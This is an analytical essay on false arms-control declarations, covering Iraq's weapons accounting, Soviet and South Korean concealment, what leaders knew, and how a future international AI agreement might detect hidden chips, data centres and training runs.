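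Blix's suspicion about anthrax also proved justified. Several months after the invasion, staff from the old programme admitted that they had hidden details of how they moved and destroyed their stocks in 1991, so Iraq had given the UN a false account of the destruction right up to the war. The Survey Group still judged that the anthrax was probably gone. Anyone who had discovered the lie in 2002 would naturally, but probably wrongly, have concluded that Iraq was hiding anthrax.

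The missiles slightly complicate the second judgment, because those that exceeded the permitted range were banned weapons. But the claim at issue in December 2002 concerned nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Iraq was substantially telling the truth about those.

### Why Iraq could not prove a true claim

In 1991, Iraq had made its claim almost impossible to prove. That spring, Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, overruled scientists who wanted to disclose everything and decided to declare only what foreigners already knew about. Iraq then secretly destroyed most of the rest, hoping to make its false denials true after the fact. Pauly (2025) reports in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion*, that the CIA later concluded Iraq had also got rid of records that could have confirmed the destruction.

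Suppose a state secretly makes 100 bombs, burns its only production ledger, blows up the bombs in the desert and later admits what it did. Inspectors dig up fragments of 80. As far as they can tell, the other 20 may have left no recognisable pieces, may be in a warehouse, or may never have existed because the state misremembered the number. Opening every warehouse would not settle the matter, because inspectors could always suspect there was another. A signed order and a tally from the day of the explosion would have helped a great deal, but the state had good reason not to write them.

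During the occupation of Iraq, the Survey Group could go anywhere, read captured files and question scientists who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein, but it still could not document that Iraq had destroyed all its biological weapons. Its head, Charles Duelfer, said that the regime had been careful to avoid written records, according to PBS (2004). In December 2002 the United States had demanded proof from Iraq that its own investigators later could not produce.

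Blix wanted documents, physical remains or testimony from people who had taken part in the destruction. Iraq could not fully prove its claim, but it could have made the claim more believable by supplying more of all three.

### What Hussein Kamel had said

After defecting to Jordan, Kamel told UNSCOM on 22 August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles. According to UNSCOM's notes of the meeting, he said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He also said that Iraq had kept missile blueprints, moulds and two launchers, which he called the first step towards resuming production.

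His word alone was not enough, since he had directed the deception and his memory was unreliable. But his claim that Saddam had disarmed deserved considerable weight, because an exile who wanted to turn the world against Saddam had little reason to invent it.

Kamel's account of the weapons' destruction had little influence on the American case for war. Vice President Dick Cheney cited his defection as a reminder that defectors often reveal more than inspections do, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made a similar remark in December 2002. Both used the defection to argue that inspectors could miss hidden weapons, but neither took account of what Kamel had said.

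Iraq's new admissions in 1995, after his defection, also convinced intelligence analysts that Iraq was an expert deceiver that confessed only when caught. The CIA later decided that Iraq had mostly stopped hiding things that year. In a passage quoted in PJ Media's *We Didnt Know Nothing* (2012), the agency conceded that analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed, and that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate".

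Kamel had described an Iraq that had no weapons but wanted to make them again. The Survey Group reached much the same conclusion nine years later. According to the Iraq Inquiry's summary of the group's report, Iraq's capability was essentially destroyed in 1991, and Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended.

### The cheater's dilemma

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq did not do more to clear itself because its leaders faced a "cheater's dilemma". Further revelations made it less likely that the Security Council would lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The danger was worse in 2002, because another confession could strengthen the case for war.

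Her research draws on captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. Her lecture *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023) describes an argument inside the Iraqi government in 1995. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit to the biological weapons. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden them among its declared chemical weapons, so the admission would force inspectors to reopen the chemical accounts too. The government compromised with the partial admission of July 1995. After Iraq admitted the rest that August, inspectors had to reopen the chemical accounts, as Kamel had predicted.

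Early in 2002 Iraqi officials considered publishing their old declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. They worried about exposing former suppliers, revealing details of their missiles and spreading weapons knowledge in breach of non-proliferation treaties. Braut-Hegghammer found nobody who objected that publication would expose an active programme. When officials wrote the December declaration, they removed some historical information Iraq had already disclosed, because they feared someone would call it evidence of a violation. The missing table of growth media may be an example.

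The other part of her explanation is that Saddam's subordinates did not always obey him. When he ordered fuller cooperation, senior officials spent hours pleading with their staff to comply and warning them that the alternative was war. Some employees still hid valuable papers, including centrifuge designs, because they hoped to sell them or were waiting for a new government. A few kept the papers in their gardens. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said the weapons were gone.

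Iraqi officials received orders never to mention nerve gas in their communications. Iraq had no nerve gas and wanted to avoid giving the Americans anything to quote, but outsiders interpreted precautions like this as attempts to remove evidence.

Pauly accepts much of this but thinks Iraqi mismanagement gets too much of the blame. In his view, Iraq's leaders also needed some assurance that honesty would bring relief, and the United States never gave them any. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. The following year Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

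Pauly's argument explains well why Iraq ended its cooperation in 1998. He acknowledges that it does not explain why Saddam let inspectors return in 2002, when he had even less reason to expect a reward. The threat of invasion is an obvious explanation. Braut-Hegghammer's account is more useful for understanding the muddled declaration that followed, since it shows why a government that had decided to cooperate still did it badly.

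### Whether Saddam was bluffing Iran

Another popular explanation is that Saddam deliberately left other countries unsure whether Iraq had banned weapons, so that Iran would not attack. Iraq and Iran had fought for eight years, and Iraqi officials believed that chemical weapons had saved them. UN inspectors suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq did not want to look weak to its neighbours. After his capture, Saddam told American interrogators that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the consequences of keeping inspectors out.

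The Survey Group's report describes Iran as the "pre-eminent motivator" of Saddam's policy, but the fuller passage, quoted in Emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), concerns his wish to rebuild his weapons after sanctions. It doesn't show that Iran also led him to pretend he already had them.

Pauly looked for signs that Iraq was bluffing and reports no new evidence of it. The records show that officials feared the United States would punish them for each new admission. Fear of Iran may well have influenced what Iraq tried to keep in 1991, and Saddam may have been glad of any remaining doubt about his weapons. But it explains Iraq's conduct in 2002 less well, because a leader who wanted Iran to believe in his weapons would hardly have sent the UN 12,000 pages denying them and then opened his palaces to inspectors.

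### How much the gaps should have counted

The commission thought it reasonable for analysts to start by assuming that Iraq probably had weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied about its programmes and failed to account for its stocks. It is harder to judge how far the declaration and the inspections should have changed the analysts' minds.

Consider an invented analyst who begins 80% sure that Iraq has weapons, then reads the declaration and finds large gaps. If Iraq has weapons, she thinks such gaps are 95% likely. If it has none, they are still 85% likely, because Iraq destroyed so much without keeping records. Her new estimate is:

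(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.76 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 82%

The gaps have raised her confidence by only two percentage points, because she expected to see them in either case. Even that increase may be too large, because UNSCOM had published most of the gaps in 1999. If they had already helped to make her 80% sure, she would be counting them twice.

Inspectors then search the sites that intelligence agencies consider most suspicious and find no weapons. She thinks this is 30% likely if Iraq has weapons and certain if it has none. Carrying forward the 0.76 and 0.17 from the first calculation gives:

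(0.76 × 0.30) ÷ (0.76 × 0.30 + 0.17 × 1) = 0.228 ÷ 0.398 ≈ 57%

She still thinks Iraq probably has weapons, but she is far less sure. If a second, independent search of the same quality also found nothing, her estimate would fall to about 29%.

The result depends heavily on the 30%. A colleague who thinks Iraq is very good at hiding weapons might put the chance of a fruitless search at 90% even if the weapons exist. He would still be about 80% sure after the first search. He could defend the 90% by pointing to 1991, when Iraq hid a biological weapons programme from inspectors who visited its main factory. But the inspectors of 2002 had better information and equipment, and they could follow up tips from foreign governments, which should have led them to something if the tips were good.

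Inspections were still at an early stage when Powell gave his verdict. By 19 December UNMOVIC had visited 44 sites and the IAEA had carried out 68 inspections, but the IAEA was still waiting for laboratory results from its samples. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Cheney said on television nine days later that the IAEA was wrong, and the invasion began on 19 March.

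According to the commission, some analysts had begun to treat evidence against hidden weapons as further proof of Iraqi concealment. In the example, this means assuming that inspectors would certainly find nothing whether or not the weapons existed, so the analyst's estimate would stay at 82% however many sites they searched.

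## False declarations made without leaders' full knowledge

In 1995 Iraq's leaders blamed Hussein Kamel for hiding weapons programmes from them, and Braut-Hegghammer later found that some Iraqi officials had withheld documents against Saddam Hussein's orders. Soviet, Russian and South Korean leaders have also said they learned late what their own officials had done. Whether such claims are true affects the remedy. Foreign governments can press a leader who ordered a false declaration to correct it, but a leader whose officials deceive him may sincerely promise a full account and then deliver another false one.

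A leader can be responsible for a false declaration in different ways, or hardly at all:

- He ordered or approved the lie. The best evidence is an order, or a paper that gave him the facts before he issued the denial.
- He avoided knowing. Somebody gave him a specific warning, and he had the power to investigate but did not use it.
- His officials deceived him. The best evidence is a false report addressed to him by someone who knew the truth.

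Much of the evidence on the Soviet leadership comes from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee. According to the Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*, they cover biological, chemical and conventional weapons and include his diaries from 1974 onwards. They are an unusually good record of what civilian leaders read and signed, but they are one official's collection, and Russia has not opened the military's files on biological weapons.

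### What Gorbachev knew about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of germ weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a huge research organisation called Biopreparat, which pretended to do civilian work. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. A military germ weapons plant stood just upwind, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

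In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described its work on genetically engineered germs. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Katayev's papers to show how Soviet officials reacted. That December senior officials decided to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In January 1990 the foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft proposing to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and to exchange some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that there had been no accident, and that an exchange would contradict Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. A day later Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov withdrew the passage, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

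On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. Gorbachev asked for an explanation, and the next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry, sent him and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze a letter about the programme. Hoffman calls Zaikov's account very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other, their president and the world.

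The letter is good evidence that officials deceived Gorbachev. It is unclear how much he had known before, but from then on he knew that a programme had existed and could no longer plead ignorance. He also heard the Western suspicions directly, including from President George H. W. Bush at Camp David on 2 June. The published documents do not show him ordering false answers. They are consistent with his having been misled and then not trying very hard to learn the rest.

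Shevardnadze has a weaker claim to ignorance. Two days after Zaikov wrote to him, he took the American secretary of state, James Baker, on a drive to a monastery outside Moscow. Baker handed him a paper on the Soviet programme, and by Baker's account Shevardnadze replied that he did not think it could be so but would check. In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft his answer, and his talking points for 1 August read "We have no biological weapons." Even if no filled weapons existed that day, the statement was a lie meant to hide a programme that the Convention banned, and Shevardnadze approved it, whatever he had known in earlier years. He later wrote in his memoirs of an unpleasant story that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that lying is always unproductive.

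British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Ken Alibek, the organisation's first deputy chief, was one of their hosts and helped to hide the Soviet biological weapons programme from them. He defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the programme had been massive and still existed.

### Yeltsin's admission and Russia's 1992 declaration

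Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's leader as the Soviet Union collapsed, told Western governments in early 1992 that the programme had existed. On 11 April he ordered an end to offensive research and the dismantling of experimental production lines, according to the online article *Soviet biological weapons program*.

Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In a newspaper interview in May 1992, he said the KGB had admitted that military work caused it. He said he had complained to the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, who told the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, to close the plant. Yeltsin believed it had been closed and learned only later that the work had moved to another region. If so, he had known about a banned programme for years and was deceived only about whether it had ended. Andropov and Ustinov had both died in 1984, so neither could confirm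 his account.

Russia made its first formal declaration about the programme that year. In 1991, members of the Convention had made a political commitment to report any offensive work since 1946 to the United Nations. Russia reported an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992, thereby admitting that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention from the start. But the US arms control agency later called the declaration incomplete and misleading in certain areas. It also contrasted Yeltsin's apparent commitment with the "old hands" who still represented Russia on biological weapons.

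Yeltsin had put the ban in the charge of a committee led by Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general who had made his career in the chemical weapons programme. A new president has few alternatives to relying on veterans of a secret programme, because only they know where everything is, but they also have the most to hide. Nothing public shows that Yeltsin ordered the omissions, and he had little reason to admit to the programme and then conceal its details. His officials probably deceived him at first. But Britain and the United States soon told him that the account was inadequate, and Russia never opened its military biological sites to them. By the mid-1990s, Yeltsin was at least as likely to be avoiding the issue as to be still deceived by his officials.

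### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze also told the Soviet parliament that the leadership had been slow to learn the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar, the illegally placed early-warning station that Soviet officials had passed off as a space tracker. He called the station, as large as an Egyptian pyramid, an open violation. He said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters" with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

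Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985 and made Shevardnadze foreign minister that July, so the four years covered almost all of their time in office. They could have found out sooner. In December 1986, according to a document published by the National Security Archive, Katayev noted that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. In September 1987, the visiting members of Congress and their party took over 1,000 photographs of the site.

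That November, Shevardnadze and five other senior officials signed a memo on how to bargain over the radar. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) calls his later claim dubious for this reason. The memo, published in English by the National Security Archive as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, never says outright that the radar was illegal. It suggests offering a moratorium on construction and, as a last resort, dismantling the equipment in return for an American promise not to leave the treaty for ten years. But it calls all "other" American accusations biased and untrue, which implies that its signers knew this one was correct.

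The public story did not change for nearly two more years. In July 1988 Karpov still said that the station tracked "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in September Shevardnadze himself offered Secretary of State George Shultz a plan to turn the radar into a new kind of centre. Shevardnadze may have meant in 1989 that the leadership took four years to agree on an admission, which is plausible.

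Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, who say that Ustinov and the General Staff originally chose the radar's site to save money. Building at a legal site near the northern city of Norilsk would have meant working in a harsh climate without roads or other infrastructure. Ustinov sat in the Politburo, so leaders had approved the lie, which Gorbachev's government inherited and continued. The CIA had worked out the reason for the site by June 1986, but its report stayed secret until 2000. In public, hardliners in the Reagan administration treated the radar as a sign that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

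### Soviet tanks and relabelled divisions

On 19 November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. A day earlier, delegates in Vienna had exchanged books listing their countries' forces. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks, about half of the 41,580 it had in the area in July 1988.

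American officials first thought that the Soviet Union had failed to declare 20,000 to 40,000 weapons. By January 1991 they had cut the estimate to 2,000 or 3,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists, because most of the equipment had left the area where the limits applied. The Soviet army had destroyed or exported some of it and moved much of the rest beyond the Urals. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told parliament that the stockpiling there was "not illegal" but a cause for concern (Hansard (1991)).

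The leadership knew about the transfers. Shevardnadze warned Gorbachev in September 1990 that they were becoming one of the main obstacles to the treaty, and in October he sent Baker the figures. On 17 December senior officials, apparently including Shevardnadze, reported to Gorbachev that a reserve of equipment beyond the Urals was "extremely necessary". Within two months most of the same officials approved instructions for the next foreign minister, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, to assure Baker, falsely, that the Soviet Union did not intend to create a strategic reserve there. Those who approved the instructions had read the December report, and most had signed it.

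The quarrel over relabelled units was different. The Soviet high command had transferred three army divisions and other equipment to naval commands, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. It also excluded armoured vehicles that guarded nuclear missiles. FAS gives these figures:

| Force that held the excluded equipment | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
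| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,791 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,516 | 1,080 |

That makes 5,529 items. An official American analysis, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, puts the total above 6,000 because it includes internal security and other organisations.

Shevardnadze seems not to have known about the relabelling. When Baker raised it at a meeting in Houston in December 1990, Shevardnadze let a general explain. James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, remembered him sitting stone-faced while the general gave a confusing answer. Shevardnadze resigned soon afterwards. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, wrote that month that the defence ministry was acting largely on its own, without the foreign ministry's knowledge or agreement.

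The generals replied that the transfers were part of a reform begun in 1987. But Soviet negotiators had several chances to mention this before the treaty was signed and didn't, which is hard to explain if the generals had told them about it.

It is less clear whether Gorbachev authorised the relabelling in advance, and no public document shows that he did. He knew the details by 4 March 1991 at the latest, when Yazov wrote to him defending it, and Bush appealed to him directly that spring. In late May Gorbachev sent the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington to settle the dispute. Lunev, in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, says that Gorbachev ordered Moiseyev not to come home without a solution. Lunev was a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, but he is not reliable on every detail. He says Yazov vowed to give up the divisions "only over his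 dead body", while the Federation of American Scientists attributes the phrase to Woolsey, who was refusing to accept Yazov's position.

In June, after a dispute of about seven months, the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval equipment against its limits. It also promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals, and to leave enough visible evidence for other states to confirm this by satellite. The armed forces had hidden the relabelling from the Soviet foreign minister, and Gorbachev tolerated it until it threatened the whole treaty.

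### South Korea's secret experiments

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. It said the government had found out only that June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists had made about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of 10.2% and a peak of 77%. At the average level, that is about 0.02 grams of uranium-235:

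25,000 g ÷ 0.02 g ≈ 1.2 million

So the scientists would have needed over a million times as much for a bomb, by the agency's measure of 25 kilograms.

Inspectors then learned of more undeclared work. In the 1980s South Korea had produced about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal, some of which was used in the laser experiments. Between 1979 and 1981, South Korean scientists had tried to enrich uranium chemically. In 1982 scientists in Seoul had dissolved irradiated uranium to study how to separate plutonium. South Korea estimated that this uranium had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium.

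South Korea's reports to the IAEA were false as well as incomplete. In May 1982 it listed the irradiated fuel as still in the reactor, although scientists had already begun to dissolve it. In September 1983 it reported the same fuel as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated.

VOA reported that Cho Chang-bom, who led the South Korean delegation, told reporters that a small group of scientists had acted "without the knowledge or authorization of the government". This is quite plausible for the laser experiments. South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised them and that about 14 scientists took part. A project of that size can go unnoticed outside a laboratory, and a minister reading the institute's accounts would have seen research on separating other elements with lasers.

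The claim is much harder to accept for the years when the IAEA was asking questions. Swipe samples taken at the Seoul laboratory in November 1997 contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The agency raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not admit the experiment until March 2004. The agency asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It had a right to refuse because its Additional Protocol was not yet in force. But somebody in authority made that decision, and South Korea kept assuring the agency that the laser programme had used no nuclear material.

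Either the institute deceived the government, or officials passed on its assurances without asking much. The published record does not identify which ministers saw the IAEA's questions. The evidence best supports the view that the institute deceived the government about the original laser work, and that the government then avoided finding out for several years.

The IAEA neither accepted nor rejected the claim of ignorance. In its report, it attributed the claim to the South Korean authorities and promised to look further into who had authorised the laser work. It listed every lapse as a failure by the Republic of Korea, because the safeguards agreement binds the state whether or not its ministers know about its laboratories' work. On 26 November 2004 the agency's board called the failures a matter of "serious concern", noted the small quantities and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. It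 did not address who knew about the work in its published conclusion (IAEA, 2004).

The board also did not find South Korea in breach of its agreement or report it to the Security Council. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) objects that Iran had done much the same and faced an open-ended investigation. It goes too far in arguing that South Korea's enrichment level could only indicate an interest in weapons. Some research reactors also use highly enriched uranium, and a tiny sample at 77% may show only that a laser worked well. Iran, unlike South Korea, was also building an industrial enrichment plant. But the complaint about the board has merit, because South Korea had filed false reports and denied the work for years, and accepting an ally's excuses more readily makes it harder to hold other countries to the rules.

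### Why officials keep facts from their leaders

Secrecy rules apply inside governments too, and in a system like the Soviet one, a leader can be ignorant of very large matters without anyone breaking a rule. When Karpov circulated his cautious draft on biological weapons in 1990, two Central Committee staff members complained that he had "no right to disclose" such information, even to 15 senior officials. Shevardnadze (1989), in *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, said that he and Gorbachev, both already junior members of the Politburo, had learned of the decision to invade Afghanistan from the radio and newspapers.

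Officials also fear the consequences of admitting an old lie, as Yazov's objection to the same draft shows. Each denial leaves the next official with more to explain, and whoever tells the leader may be blamed for a decision someone else made 15 years earlier.

Money was also a factor. Biopreparat's institutes would have lost their main work if the programme had ended, and the Soviet army avoided much of the cost of destroying thousands of tanks to the treaty's exacting standards by moving them. The South Korean case may have had more to do with pride than money, since the government said that the plutonium experiment had merely satisfied the scientists' curiosity. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, from the Nautilus Institute, notes that most analysts had expected the government to rein in such scientists because the country gained so much from a clean record.

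The same habits make "we did not know" a convenient defence. Outsiders can rarely disprove it without secret files. It puts the blame on people who are junior, dead or abroad, and it lets a government correct its declaration without admitting that it meant to deceive anyone. Other governments may prefer to accept it when they want to keep working with the leader concerned. Shevardnadze's claim about the radar sounded reasonable until historians found a memo he had signed two years earlier, which shows why governments should look for dated evidence of what a leader knew.

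### What a signature from the top is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a declaration is complete. The president signs it after reading a summary by the officials who wrote the declaration. He would have signed it whether or not it was complete, because he had no way to notice an omission. His signature is therefore not evidence that the declaration is complete, and the analyst's estimate should stay at 50%.

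Now suppose the president has auditors who do not work for those officials. They would find a serious omission 60% of the time, and he would then refuse to sign. He always signs a complete declaration but signs an incomplete one only 40% of the time, so the estimate becomes:

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 71%

This works only if he wants the truth. A president who ordered the lie would ignore his auditors and sign anyway.

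A declaration has legal and political effects even if the leader who signs it cannot verify it. The state is responsible for its accuracy, so South Korea had to correct its reports even though it blamed its scientists. A declaration also changes what subordinates are authorized to do. A Russian scientist who had been ordered to work on germ weapons was disobeying the president if he continued after Yeltsin's decree, and a colleague who reported him could cite the decree.

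Leaders can also make their officials' reports more reliable by letting outsiders test them. South Korea's institute had kept its laser work quiet for four years. The government says it discovered the work in June 2004, while preparing the expanded declaration required by its new Additional Protocol. It had already told inspectors that they could take samples at the laser centre after it submitted that declaration, so anyone at the institute who knew about the uranium could see that swipe samples might soon reveal it.

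## What could expose a false declaration about AI

The South Korean scientists had to worry about swipe samples because uranium leaves particles behind. Laboratory analysis is less likely to expose a false declaration about AI, since much of a state's AI work consists of computer files. No arms control treaty yet requires states to declare their AI, but researchers have proposed agreements that would, and have studied how inspectors might check the declarations.

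Such an agreement could cover a state's AI chips, its data centres, its training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model), the systems its armed forces use, its test results, and its rules on when a human must approve an action. A false entry is easiest to expose if it leaves a trace with somebody the declaring ministry does not control:

| What the state declares | Traces outside the ministry |
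|---|---|
| Chips | Good: records of makers, sellers and shippers |
| Data centres | Good for large sites, poor for small ones: buildings, heat, power supply |
| Training runs | Some: electricity use, staff, hired computing companies |
| Military systems in use | Patchy: contractors, leaks, wreckage |
| Test results | Few, unless outsiders can repeat the test |
| Rules of human approval | Almost none |

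The entries near the bottom matter most for military AI.

### Counting chips

Chips suit the kind of accounting that UNSCOM applied to Iraq's growth media, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that only three make the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors could calculate:

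missing chips = imported + made at home − exported − scrapped − declared

Suppose a state has imported 1,000,000 chips, made and exported none, scrapped 40,000 and declared 920,000. Another 40,000 are missing, and the state has to explain where they went.

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Locating the chips is harder. The data centres Epoch AI has identified hold just 15% of them, though it looked only for large ones.

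The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more optimistic. In its Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together, the two governments use customer records to find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). This is consistent with Epoch AI's lower figure, since Epoch AI works from public information and the forecasters assume that both governments give access to their companies' records. But the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. The forecasters acknowledge in *Additional research for Plan A* that they remain quite uncertain about secret projects.

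Sales records show who first bought a chip, but smugglers can then move it elsewhere. Gregory Allen testified to a US House committee that smugglers were moving Nvidia's H100 chips on a large scale by early 2024, despite American export controls. He cited journalists who had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of a deal worth more than $100 million. When smugglers learned that an inspection was coming, some copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other equipment, so an inspector who checked only the labels would not have noticed that the servers were gone.

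Chips that a state makes itself are another weak point, as home-made missiles were in Iraq. China designs and makes its own chips, so a balance of its chips would depend on inspectors inside its factories.

### Heat, power and buildings

A large data centre is easy to spot. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and searches building permits for addresses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images could be one independent check on a future AI agreement.

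Smaller data centres look like ordinary buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants that look odd on a building of that size. The cooling for 1,000 chips could belong to a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may detect more, but a state trying to hide a site could also conceal it better than companies that were not trying to hide theirs.

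Aerial images can help check claims about a data centre's power supply, as a dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began installing gas turbines there to power a huge data centre. It later applied for a permit for 15. On 9 April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group that opposed the turbines, had the site photographed from the air and counted 35. Days later the city's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. The group then commissioned thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation, according to its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. Gas Outlook put the number giving off heat at 33.

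The ordinary photographs could not have settled the matter, because an idle turbine looks much like a running one. The thermal images were strong evidence, even though they came from an opponent of the project. They were released up to two weeks after the mayor spoke, and more turbines could have started in that time, but a jump from 15 to 33 seems unlikely. At xAI's next site, in Southaven, Mississippi, neighbours first noticed the turbines by their noise, and Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that a drone with a thermal camera later filmed them running.

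The turbines in Memphis were not hidden and campaigners were free to fly over them, but a government can close its airspace, put a data centre underground or connect it to a steelworks' power supply. The turbines' heat also did not show what the computers were doing. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, concedes that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

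### How soon inspectors would need to find a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site must be for searchers to find it, but not how long the search would take. It is easier to calculate how quickly hidden chips could do something forbidden.

A draft treaty provides a useful limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Assume that each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for a well-run cluster. Then:

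time in seconds = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

| Hidden H100 chips | How visible the site is | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Fits in a cupboard | 5 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 4 weeks |
| 10,000 | Usually visible to satellites if nobody hides it | 3 days |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours |

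A search that took a year could still prove the declaration false, but it would come too late to stop the training run. By then the state could have copied the finished model elsewhere. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks rightly distinguishes when detection happens from whether it is possible.

How much the delay matters depends on what the treaty is for. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is deliberately low, and several existing models have passed it. The AI Futures Project estimated that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the 1.5% of chips it had hidden. If that is right, inspectors would have years to find the site. But the estimate depends on how fast a small secret project could improve its algorithms, which is hard to know.

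The table also helps to explain why the draft treaty requires states to put any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored site. A cheat could spread the work over many groups of 16, but matching a site with 10,000 chips would take 625 groups, and they would have to exchange a great deal of data. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) introduces a study of how to detect this. Using more sites weakens the signals from each one, but it also requires more purchases and lets more people know about the operation.

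### Staff, captured records and use

Those people may be the best source of all. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors whom companies had named for some well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose that each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. For a staff of 300, the chance that at least one does so is:

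1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

For a staff of 20, the chance that someone talks is under 10%. The true chance could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them. AI could also do more of the work, leaving fewer people who could talk. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but a state that was already cheating would probably remove that behaviour. Reports also only help if somebody listens, and the West did not listen when Mirzayanov first spoke out.

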